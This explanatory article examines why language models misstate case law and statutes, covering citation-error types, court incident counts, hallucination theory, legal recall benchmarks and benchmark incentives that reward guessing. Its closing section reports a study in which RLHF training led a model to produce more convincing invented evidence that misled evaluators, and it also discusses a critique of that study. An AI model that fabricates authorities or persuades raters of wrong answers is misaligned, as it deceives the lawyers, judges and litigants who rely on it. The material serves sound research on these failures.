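# Why AI systems misread statutes and precedents: fluency and accuracy in generated legal text

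## How language models write about law, and what counts as a misreading

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Lawyers, judges and people without a lawyer now use them to look for cases, summarise judgments and draft court papers. The prose usually reads like competent legal writing, but it is sometimes wrong about the law. It may cite a case that does not exist, attribute a rule to a real case in which the court never laid it down, or quote a statute as containing words the legislature never enacted.

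Such errors are generally called hallucinations, though usage varies. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, applies the term to incorrect or misleading output in general. A narrower definition is output presented as fact that is false or that its source does not support. Inventing an authority is called fabrication, and citing a real authority for a proposition it does not support is called misgrounding. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the fake citation the best-known mistake and says the others are harder to see because they cite real cases and can look like ordinary legal writing.

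### From tokens to legal prose

A model works in units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "508 U.S.", which begins a citation to a US Supreme Court decision, the likely next items are a page number and then a year in brackets. This process doesn't check a law report to see whether a case begins on that page. Developers who want that check have to attach a search tool.

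The probabilities come from the model's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that developers tune in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a large body of text, which typically includes judgments, statutes and legal commentary, and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model learns vocabulary, style and a good deal of fact this way. Whatever it can then state without being given a document is called its parametric knowledge. In post-training, the developers adjust the same weights using sample answers, people's ratings of competing answers, or automatic rewards for output that passes some test. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Neither stage produces a list of legal rules inside the model that an editor could open and correct line by line.

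Language models can easily imitate the form of legal writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who tracks AI errors in court, told the news agency AFP that citations and legal arguments always follow the same format, which makes it easy to fill in the template with fakes (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). A citation can list the volume, reporter and page in the right order even when the case doesn't exist.

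### What there is to misread

The American case *Smith v. United States* (1993) illustrates nearly all the terms needed to decide whether someone has misread a legal text. A man had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. A statute (a law enacted by a legislature) added a long prison term for anyone who "uses" a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. The court had to decide whether trading a gun counts as using it.

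The Supreme Court ruled that it does. That is the holding, the legal rule a court decides and applies to resolve a case, which lower courts must then follow. The disposition is the order the court makes at the end of the case. In *Smith* the justices affirmed the judgment of the court below, so the sentence stood. Holding and disposition are easy to confuse, but a court can reverse a judgment while agreeing with most of the law in it.

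The majority remarked that a person who merely scratched an itch with a gun would not fall under the statute, since the scratching would not further the drug crime. Nobody in the case had done that, so the decision did not need the remark. Lawyers call such remarks dicta, and later courts may find them persuasive but are free to ignore them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote a dissent, the opinion of a judge who disagrees with the outcome. He argued that in ordinary English, using a gun means using it as a weapon. A dissent does not state the law, although it appears in the same published document as the majority opinion and is often written in equally assured prose.

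The majority also relied on legislative intent, or what Congress was trying to achieve. It reasoned that legislators knew guns and drugs were a dangerous combination and had no evident reason to exempt barter. Scalia replied with the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. This rule is a doctrine, a principle that courts have built up over many cases.

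Subsequent treatment is what later courts and legislatures do to a decision. A later court can follow a precedent, overrule it, or distinguish it by finding that the new facts differ in a way that matters. A legislature can supersede it by changing the statute. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a person who *receives* a gun in exchange for drugs does not "use" it, but left in place the holding in *Smith* that a person who trades a gun away for drugs does. Between the two decisions, Congress amended the statute to cover people who possess a gun in furtherance of a drug trafficking crime.

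A memo on *Smith* could therefore contain no false citations and still get the case wrong. It could present Scalia's view as the Court's, treat the itch example as the point decided, misstate the outcome as a reversal, or apply the case to a dealer who took a gun as payment.

### True, supported, or merely well written

The following sentence is fluent, in that its grammar and legal style are in order: "Before questioning a suspect in custody, police must warn him of his right to remain silent. *Gideon v. Wainwright*, 372 U.S. 335 (1963)." It is also correct as a short statement of American law, but the case it cites does not support it. The rule comes from *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). *Gideon* concerned the right to a court-appointed lawyer for defendants who cannot afford one.

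A brief can also describe a case accurately but get the law wrong. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court held that a state could require separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. A brief that cited *Plessy* for that rule today would make this mistake, because the Court abandoned the rule in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) and the decisions that followed.

Anyone who tests a model has to decide whether to check that the rule is right, that the sentence matches the cited opinion, or both. The *Gideon* sentence passes if only the rule is checked, and the *Plessy* sentence passes if it is only compared with the cited opinion. Fluency doesn't show that a sentence would pass either check, though readers tend to assume it does. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that the basic experience of using AI products still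 encourages people to assume that a polished answer is correct.

Legal writing often describes what a source supports in very few words. Courts commonly follow a citation with a parenthetical that states the holding in a phrase. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) offers the example "holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store". Consideration is what each side gives in return under a contract. A few wrong words in the parenthetical misstate the precedent even though the citation itself is correct.

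### Five kinds of bad citation

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors that courts had discussed in real filings into five types. The types follow the parts of an American citation. In *Smith v. United States*, 508 U.S. 223, 228 (1993), the case is in volume 508 of the *United States Reports*, starting at page 223, and 228 is the pincite, the exact page the writer relies on.

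A **non-existent citation** matches no real case. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which nobody can find. In a **case name mismatch**, the name and the reference belong to different cases. An attorney in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025) cited a Pennsylvania decision called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, but gave the number that Westlaw, a legal database, uses for *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a case from a federal court in New York.

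An **incorrect pincite** gives the wrong page of the right case, as when "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511". Liu and colleagues constructed this example. The court case they pair with it, *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), fits less well because the attorney had given no pincite. The judge warned that he would disregard case citations without one.

A **verbatim misquote** is a passage in quotation marks whose exact words do not appear in the cited opinion. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2025) attributed a line about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), which does not contain it. A misquote need not distort the law. Liu and colleagues made misquotes for their test set by swapping one or two words for synonyms, which made the quotations inaccurate but preserved their meaning.

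In **content misrepresentation**, the type closest to misreading in the everyday sense, the cited case exists but does not support the proposition. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a defence attorney wrote that a Pennsylvania court, in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, had emphasised a plaintiff's duty to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The opinion does not address that point. All the imagined mistakes about *Smith* would also fall under this broad category.

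Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup is enough to catch non-existent citations and name mismatches, but catching wrong pincites, misquotes and misrepresented content requires checking the opinion itself. CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, offers such a lookup. Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, says the tool shows that a case exists and where to read it, but finding out whether the case supports the point takes a careful read.

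Even with the opinion open, some errors take more work to find than others. A reader can check a quotation with a text search, but checking a pincite requires a copy with the official page numbers, which free databases often lack. To find misrepresented content, the reader has to work out which passages are holding, which are dicta and which belong to a dissent, and then compare the rule with the sentence in the brief. Liu and colleagues counted only non-existent cases and name mismatches when they measured how often ChatGPT models generate bad citations, and they describe the resulting rates as a conservative lower bound.

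Their scheme leaves out some misreadings. A brief can quote an overruled case accurately, with the right page and holding, and still misstate the law. Catching this error takes a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated a case. Charlotin labels it separately, as "outdated advice", and applied the label to a January 2026 Kansas appeal in which a litigant had relied on overturned case law.

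The five types also concern citations to cases, but AI tools can misstate statutes too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a temporary restraining order from a federal judge in Mississippi that contained invented excerpts of the legislation in dispute, after a law clerk had used a generative AI tool. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the preliminary injunction in the case and sent the case to another judge.

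### Counting the errors that courts notice

Journalists and scholars most often quote figures from Charlotin's database. Demir reported that it contained 2,203 court matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

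AI-generated legal filings have misrepresented cases from the start. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which two lawyers filed a brief full of ChatGPT's inventions, is famous for its fake cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists seven misrepresented cases in its entry for *Mata*, along with ten fabricated authorities and one false quotation.

These are counts of court findings. Apart from a few judgment calls, Charlotin includes a decision only where the court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and he states that he does not track all fake citations. Nobody can turn the total into an error rate for any model, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI, how many errors they corrected before filing, or how many the judge and the other side missed. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law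 incidents* (2026) reports that the model was not identifiable in most incidents up to mid-December 2025. Charlotin told Robert that coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The same caution applies to the trend. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. He may be right, but more careful lawyers would also lower the count, as would a shift from invented cases to misread ones, which judges catch less often.

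*Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a 2026 decision of the federal court in Manhattan, shows how a count of fabricated citations can leave out misread cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined an attorney $2,500 for two briefs with fabricated citations. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his definition. He counted a citation as fabricated only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not where the attorney had placed it and had nothing to do with her point. He excluded real, supportive cases cited with a wrong volume or page, and correct citations with a wrong case name. He also excluded cases on the right topic whose holding the attorney had "completely mischaracterized", although he thought such a citation "grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions".

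The judge's narrow list of fabrications suited his purpose. The attorney never coherently explained where the citations came from, and the judge reasoned that only a deliberate forger or an AI system could have produced them. A mischaracterised holding would not have supported that inference, because lawyers were overstating precedents long before chatbots existed. But anyone who uses his list to count AI errors will miss the misreadings in the same briefs.

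Other judges have defined misreading differently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, reviewing a 2025 motion, identified eight authorities that did not support the stated proposition, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief she had drafted largely or wholly with AI. The court's list of faults included assertions that the case law did not support.

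Misreadings seldom appear in the database alone. Among the fifty most recent decisions that Charlotin listed at the end of May 2026, 28 are labeled for misrepresented law. Of those, 26 are also labeled for fabricated material, and another, *USA ex rels. v. Barton Associates*, is also labeled for a false quotation. Only *Butler v. Fidelity Management & Research* is labeled for misrepresentation alone. The overlap is more likely to arise because invented cases prompt judges to suspect AI than because AI-drafted briefs usually contain both kinds of error. If so, a brief that misreads the law but cites only real cases will mostly pass as ordinary bad lawyering. Some of the 933 matters may also include misreadings wrongly attributed to AI, because once a judge has found one fake case in a brief, a holding that the lawyer misread unaided can be blamed on AI too.

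## How pretraining teaches legal wording, and why little-cited cases come out wrong

During pretraining, developers track a model's progress with a number called the loss. For a passage of n tokens, the loss is

L = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, based on everything before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. Training lowers this sum over a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens. The formula doesn't distinguish legal facts from other text, so "affirmed" and a comma are counted in the same way.

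### What a wrong outcome costs

Suppose the corpus contains a 200-token summary of an appeal. The model's loss on it averages 0.5 nats a token, or 100 nats in all. Most of the summary is standard phrasing about the parties, the standard of review and the arguments on each side. The outcome appears near the end. The court reversed, but the model gives "reversed" a probability of 0.4 and "affirmed" 0.6.

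That word adds −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, to the loss. If the model had given the correct outcome a probability of 1, the total loss would have dropped from 100 nats to 99.08, or by less than 1%. Raising the probability of ten routine words from 0.9 to 1 would have lowered the loss slightly more, by about 1.05 nats.

When the model writes the summary itself, it prints "affirmed" every time if the software always takes the likeliest word, and six times in ten if the software draws words at random according to their probabilities. When it does, the summary gets the disposition of the case wrong, even if every other sentence is accurate and well phrased.

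Training rewards true statements that the corpus records often, even though facts make up so little of the total loss. It corrects a model most strongly where its prediction was worst. In a standard model, the gradient on the correct word's score is proportional to one minus the word's probability, which is 0.6 for "reversed" and only 0.1 for a routine word at 0.9. Repetition also matters, because if a thousand documents report the same outcome, a model that learns it lowers its loss by 0.92 nats on each. Many texts record that *Brown v. Board of Education* ended lawful school segregation, and a model that found the opposite more probable would have a higher loss on each of them.

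For an obscure appeal, the 0.6 probability of "affirmed" may be a sensible estimate. If six in ten comparable appeals end in an affirmance, a model that knows nothing else about the case can't make a better prediction. But when the software has to print one word, the reader sees "affirmed" and not the probability.

### Why clean training text does not prevent errors

Training text contains plenty of mistakes, and a model can repeat them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, conclude that a model would generally still make errors if the text had none, and they derive a lower bound on how many.

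A model that always replied "I don't know" or recited training documents at random would never err. But such a model would not match the distribution of the text as a whole, which is the goal of pretraining. The bound therefore concerns models that match this distribution reasonably well.

The proof compares writing with judging. Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test without any further training: it counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write g for the share of the model's own output that is false, and m for the share of test items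 it misjudges. Then

g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that cannot tell valid statements from errors must produce errors when it writes.

For example, a volume of reports might have 1,000 pages on which a case could begin, and the model might have no information about which is right. It then gives each page a probability of 1/1,000. There are 999 wrong pages, so the threshold is 1/999. Every page's probability is just below that, so the model rejects them all. This is correct for the wrong pages but incorrect for the true one, which makes m one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/999, or about 0.999, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 999 in 1,000 when it names a page.

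The last term, δ, measures one kind of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up. If the two differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so ordinary pretraining should leave δ small. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors follow naturally from the standard training objective. The argument is weaker for post-trained models because post-training often uses other objectives.

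They also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for every system. A program that used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would not hallucinate. Similarly, a legal tool that only reported entries from a checked table of cases could avoid inventing cases, although it couldn't draft a brief.

The middle term, |V|/|E|, limits what the bound can show. For the first page of a case there is one right answer and a great many wrong ones, so the term hardly matters. For "affirmed or reversed" there is one of each, the term equals 1, and the bound becomes useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with C options, exactly one right answer and no option to abstain:

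g ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × m*

Here m* is the lowest misjudgment rate that a model of the given type can achieve with any weights and threshold. With two options, the bound reduces to g ≥ m*. If the best such model misjudges 30% of outcomes, every model of that type that must name an outcome will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

### Facts seen only once

The size of m depends on what the model has to learn. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words. Knowing a million birthdays does not help a model with the next one, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts. In their mathematical model, each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random from a set, independently of the answers to other questions, and can be stated in only one way. The training text contains either that answer or an abstention.

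The key quantity is the singleton rate, s. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on those examples satisfies

g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with |E| now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

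The model may well remember facts it saw only once. These singletons matter because they indicate how much the corpus left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, then roughly a fifth of future catches will belong to species not yet seen. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in the corpus, people will ask about many that the model never saw. The model could decline to answer those questions, but the training text does answer such questions, so a model that declined far more often than the text would have a large δ.

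The correction for sample size is also considerable. With ten thousand training examples it is about 0.90, which cancels almost all of the bound. It falls to 0.12 with a million examples and about 0.015 with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible, because an efficient method has an error rate at most slightly above s.

According to *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, the older framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 bound extends, has no notion of truth based on meaning. In that framework, a fact is whatever the document distribution can contain. Kalai and colleagues do separate valid statements from errors, but they assume that the training text holds only valid ones. Legal text does not meet that assumption, because a complete set of American law reports contains the rule of *Plessy v. Ferguson*, every dissent and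 every holding that a later court abandoned. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the training text is unreliable, though their formula doesn't give the size of the increase.

### How well case law fits the theory

Case law is partly arbitrary and partly patterned. A decision's volume and page numbers are nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, since they depend on when the court decided the case and what else the publisher printed. The judge's name and the date are similarly arbitrary. The outcome is easier to guess, because appeal courts affirm more often than they reverse and some arguments usually fail. The holding is even more predictable. A reader who knows contract law can often guess roughly what a court said about consideration, and can phrase it in many ways, whereas the theorem allows only one wording.

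The theory therefore applies best to citations and least well to holdings. A model that has learned doctrine well but hasn't memorized a particular case will tend to produce the holding that similar cases usually have. That answer is wrong whenever the court did something unusual, which is often why lawyers cite the case.

Later opinions, textbooks and newspapers restate a landmark decision thousands of times. Most opinions attract few later citations and almost no commentary, so the opinion itself may be the only training text that contains the facts of the case. Some decisions are hard to find in free text at all. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed from 2012 to 2021, and found no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%, in the free database CourtListener. Most of the unmatched citations used numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw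 or Lexis. CourtListener may hold some of these opinions without those numbers, so the 10% may overstate how many are missing. Even so, freely available training text could include such an opinion many times without the number that lawyers use to cite it.

To calculate an expected error rate from the training data, someone would have to count how often each fact about each case appears in it. The available evidence comes from asking models about cases and checking whether they do worse on obscure ones.

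### The recall tests of 2024

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this kind. They drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the American federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where trials take place. They spread the samples over time and, for the lower courts, over regions. They then asked four models about the cases: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now several generations old. The models had to answer from what they had learned in training, without looking anything up.

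The models had to complete fourteen tasks. In the easiest, they had to say whether a case exists, which court decided it, how to cite it or who wrote the majority opinion. Harder tasks required the disposition, a quotation, an authority that the opinion cites, or the year in which the Supreme Court overruled the case. In the hardest, the models had to say whether two cases agree, or give a case's facts, procedural stage, later history, legal question or central holding. Separate questions with false premises tested whether the models would go along with a user's mistake.

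Dahl and colleagues had databases with the right answers for nine tasks. On these tasks combined, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69%, PaLM 2 72% and Llama 2 88%. For the other five tasks, which had no answer key, they asked each question twice with some randomness in the model's output and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, but a model can also repeat the same mistake, so this method gives only a lower bound on the error rate.

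The table gives GPT-4's error rates on six tasks. The central holding figures come from 100 cases per level and are lower bounds. For the other tasks, the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
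| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Affirmed or reversed? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

All four models, including GPT-4, did little better than a coin toss on "affirmed or reversed", the task closest to the invented summary above. A model that gave the same answer for every case would also score about 50% if half the cases were affirmed and half reversed.

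Overall, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Part of this gap is unrelated to how well known the cases are. Naming the court is trivial for a Supreme Court case because the citation contains "U.S.", while a district court question has 94 possible answers. Two rows of the table also show the opposite pattern, with GPT-4 giving more accurate citations for district court cases than for Supreme Court ones.

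Comparing cases within the Supreme Court avoids the problem of unequal questions. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's cases by PageRank, a measure of how central a case is in the citation network. Models made fewer errors on more central cases, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate dropped sharply above roughly the 90th percentile. We would expect this pattern if models learn facts that the corpus repeats. It is a correlation, though, and famous cases may differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as having a clearer holding.

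Errors followed a similar pattern over time and were most common on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases and least common on those of the Warren Court, from 1953 to 1969. The newest cases were in the training data, since the sample ended in 2015, well before that data did, but writers had had less time to discuss them. The geographic results fit the pattern less well. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits, which include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

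When the models couldn't identify who had written a Supreme Court opinion, their answers tended to repeat a few names. Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean, a justice better known for his dissents. The names are real and plausible, so a reader who doesn't know the case has no reason to doubt them.

The lower bounds on hallucination rates for holdings were well below the true rates. Liu and colleagues took 300 statements of central holdings that Dahl's team had collected, one per case, and chose answers that had passed the contradiction test where possible. By the original labels, 115 of the 300 were free of hallucination, but a manual check of all 300 against Westlaw found only 42. Many of the models' mistakes were evidently consistent, so asking the same question twice would not have exposed them.

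### When the model chooses its own cases

People usually describe a dispute to a chatbot and ask for a draft with authorities, rather than asking about a random appeal from 1911. Liu and colleagues tested such requests on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They wrote 92 prompts by working backwards from real court filings that contained AI errors. In one prompt, a magistrate judge has recommended against letting a woman sue without paying court fees. The prompt describes her finances and asks for an objection that cites relevant cases. The drafts contained over 8,000 case citations, about eleven per document, and the team checked all of them on CourtListener and Westlaw.

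Around 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were bad. An early GPT-4o model, released in mid-2024, had the lowest rate, at 1.23%. The rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. According to a statistical test, a difference that large between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

The score counts only invented cases and name mismatches, so a draft could misstate the holding of every case it cited and still score zero. The prompts also came from filings that already contained errors, so they may be harder than average.

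Liu and colleagues do not report whether the models could search the web. The numbers measure what the models learned in training, but if search was available, they also measure how often a model searched and how well it used what it found. The team concludes only that error rates in free or cheap models are probably not improving. The experiment doesn't cover paid models or specialised legal tools.

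The fall from GPT-4's 58% in the recall tests to GPT-4o's 1.23% is not all progress, because the cases were chosen differently. Dahl and colleagues chose the cases in the recall tests, and most were obscure. Here the models chose, and a model that writes a brief can stick to cases it knows well. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 later citations. The median for GPT-4o was only 105, so it cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 and still invented far less. Accuracy therefore depends on more than how often a case appears in the corpus, since a better model remembers more from the same text. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so the number of bad citations per brief can rise even when the rate per citation doesn't.

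The choice of database can greatly change measured hallucination rates. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same generated texts against two snapshots of one national legal registry, built about ten weeks apart. The measured rate was 15–21% with one snapshot and 0.1–1.1% with the other, and the ranking of the four systems also changed. In such a check, a real citation that is missing from the database looks the same as an invented one. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Westlaw alongside CourtListener.

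### Recall in later models

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models without search, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. They turned each of 1,000 American opinions from the past decade into a question a lawyer might ask, then had the models list the authorities the court had relied on. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and were lowered by both wrong and missing citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.80.

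The result suggests that models cannot reconstruct the list of authorities behind an ordinary opinion. It does not show that 93% of the model's citations were invented, because a real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court did not cite it. The models were also limited to 400 tokens per answer. Training on more legal text did not solve the problem. SaulLM-54B, a model built for law, scored 3.77, about the same as the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B at 3.82.

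Chen and colleagues found that models did much better when they only had to check a citation or a case reference, scoring between 40 and 96. One result makes it doubtful that this shows judging is easier than writing. A very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 0.06 when it had to name the authorities but 90.81 when it had to verify whether a cited case was the right one. A model that can name almost no cases is unlikely to know whether a given case is right, so some of those points probably came from something other than knowledge of the case.

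### Why models recall statutes better than precedents

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) compared how accurately models cite statutes and precedents. They gave o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question three times, once with the question alone, once with sample answers added, and once with both sample answers and the relevant statutes. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the 189 answers. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 of the 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%).

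The supplied statutes are an obvious reason for the gap, but they cannot explain all of it. In the setting with statutes, the models made 1,074 mentions, 161 of them false. The gap elsewhere would be smallest if all those false mentions were precedents and all the true ones were statutes. Even then, the models would have got 134 of 280 precedents (48%) wrong in the other settings, against 381 of 1,662 statutes (23%). Some exam questions also include excerpts from legislation, which helps with statutes in every setting.

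Frequency probably explains much of the rest. A country has a limited number of major codes, whose articles are cited over and over in judgments, textbooks and commentaries. There are far more precedents, and most are rarely cited. An article number is as arbitrary, in Kalai and colleagues' sense, as the date of a judgment, but the corpus repeats it often enough for a model to learn it.

How the annotator checked answers may widen the gap. If an answer gave only a name or number, the annotator marked it false when it did not match an actual law or precedent. The Japanese Civil Code has more than a thousand numbered articles, so a guessed number will often match a real article, even if that article deals with something else. Japanese lawyers usually identify a judgment by its court and date, and a guessed date is much less likely to match a real judgment. A model could therefore appear more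 accurate on statutes than on precedents even if it was guessing at both.

Over the three settings, o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions, about 80%. When given only the questions, it mentioned 681 authorities and got 34.7% of them wrong, while GPT-4o mentioned 103 and got 11.7% wrong. The law professors who graded the answers still gave o3 a higher average score on those questions, 29.8 out of 100 against 16.2 for GPT-4o. All three models are old by now, and Choi and colleagues relied on a single annotator for the authorities, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the difference.

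More recent results on statutes alone look better for the strongest models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on citing sections of Thai law from memory. The best almost never cited a section that doesn't exist, but weaker models still did. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with additional legal post-training invented 11.1%. Across all models, 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that isn't in the statute book, and most of those came from two small Nemotron models. The other 3,606 named a real law but a section it doesn't have. A real section cited for a rule it doesn't contain would not have counted as invented.

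## Why models answer when they should abstain

A chatbot that can't recall a case could say so. The pretraining bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and developers can use post-training to teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods reduce hallucinations such as common misconceptions. But asking a model to abstain is often not enough. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

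### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a test asks in which year the Supreme Court overruled a certain case, and a model has a 30% chance of naming the right year. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

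Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points by answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points and the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is now better. (The paper gives this deduction as 2, evidently a slip, because the formula yields 3.) With t = 0.5, the guess earns −0.4.

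The test instructions have to state the confidence threshold for answering because the best strategy depends on it. If test designers hide the penalty for wrong answers, its size determines whether a model that answers readily outscores a cautious one. If they state the threshold, a model can abstain more often when it is higher, and an auditor could check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises.

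Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. On such tests, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who choose between versions by these scores will tend to keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can change this while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

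This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much of any model's error rate comes from scoring. None of the ten benchmarks is specifically legal, but legal tests mostly have the same design. In almost all the legal datasets with checkable answers that Demir reviews, the correct answer is among the options and every error counts the same.

### Training on approval

Developers also train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This procedure doesn't require anyone to check the answers against legal sources. If raters prefer an answer that names a case and a filing deadline to one that says the deadline needs checking, the reward model will learn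 that preference whether or not the deadline is right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. They also tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. A small model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage.

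Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained with a reward model built from public chatbot ratings, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. In a programming test with a different model, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

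*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes how much that paper shows about ordinary RLHF. According to their post for ICLR, which also published the original paper, the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

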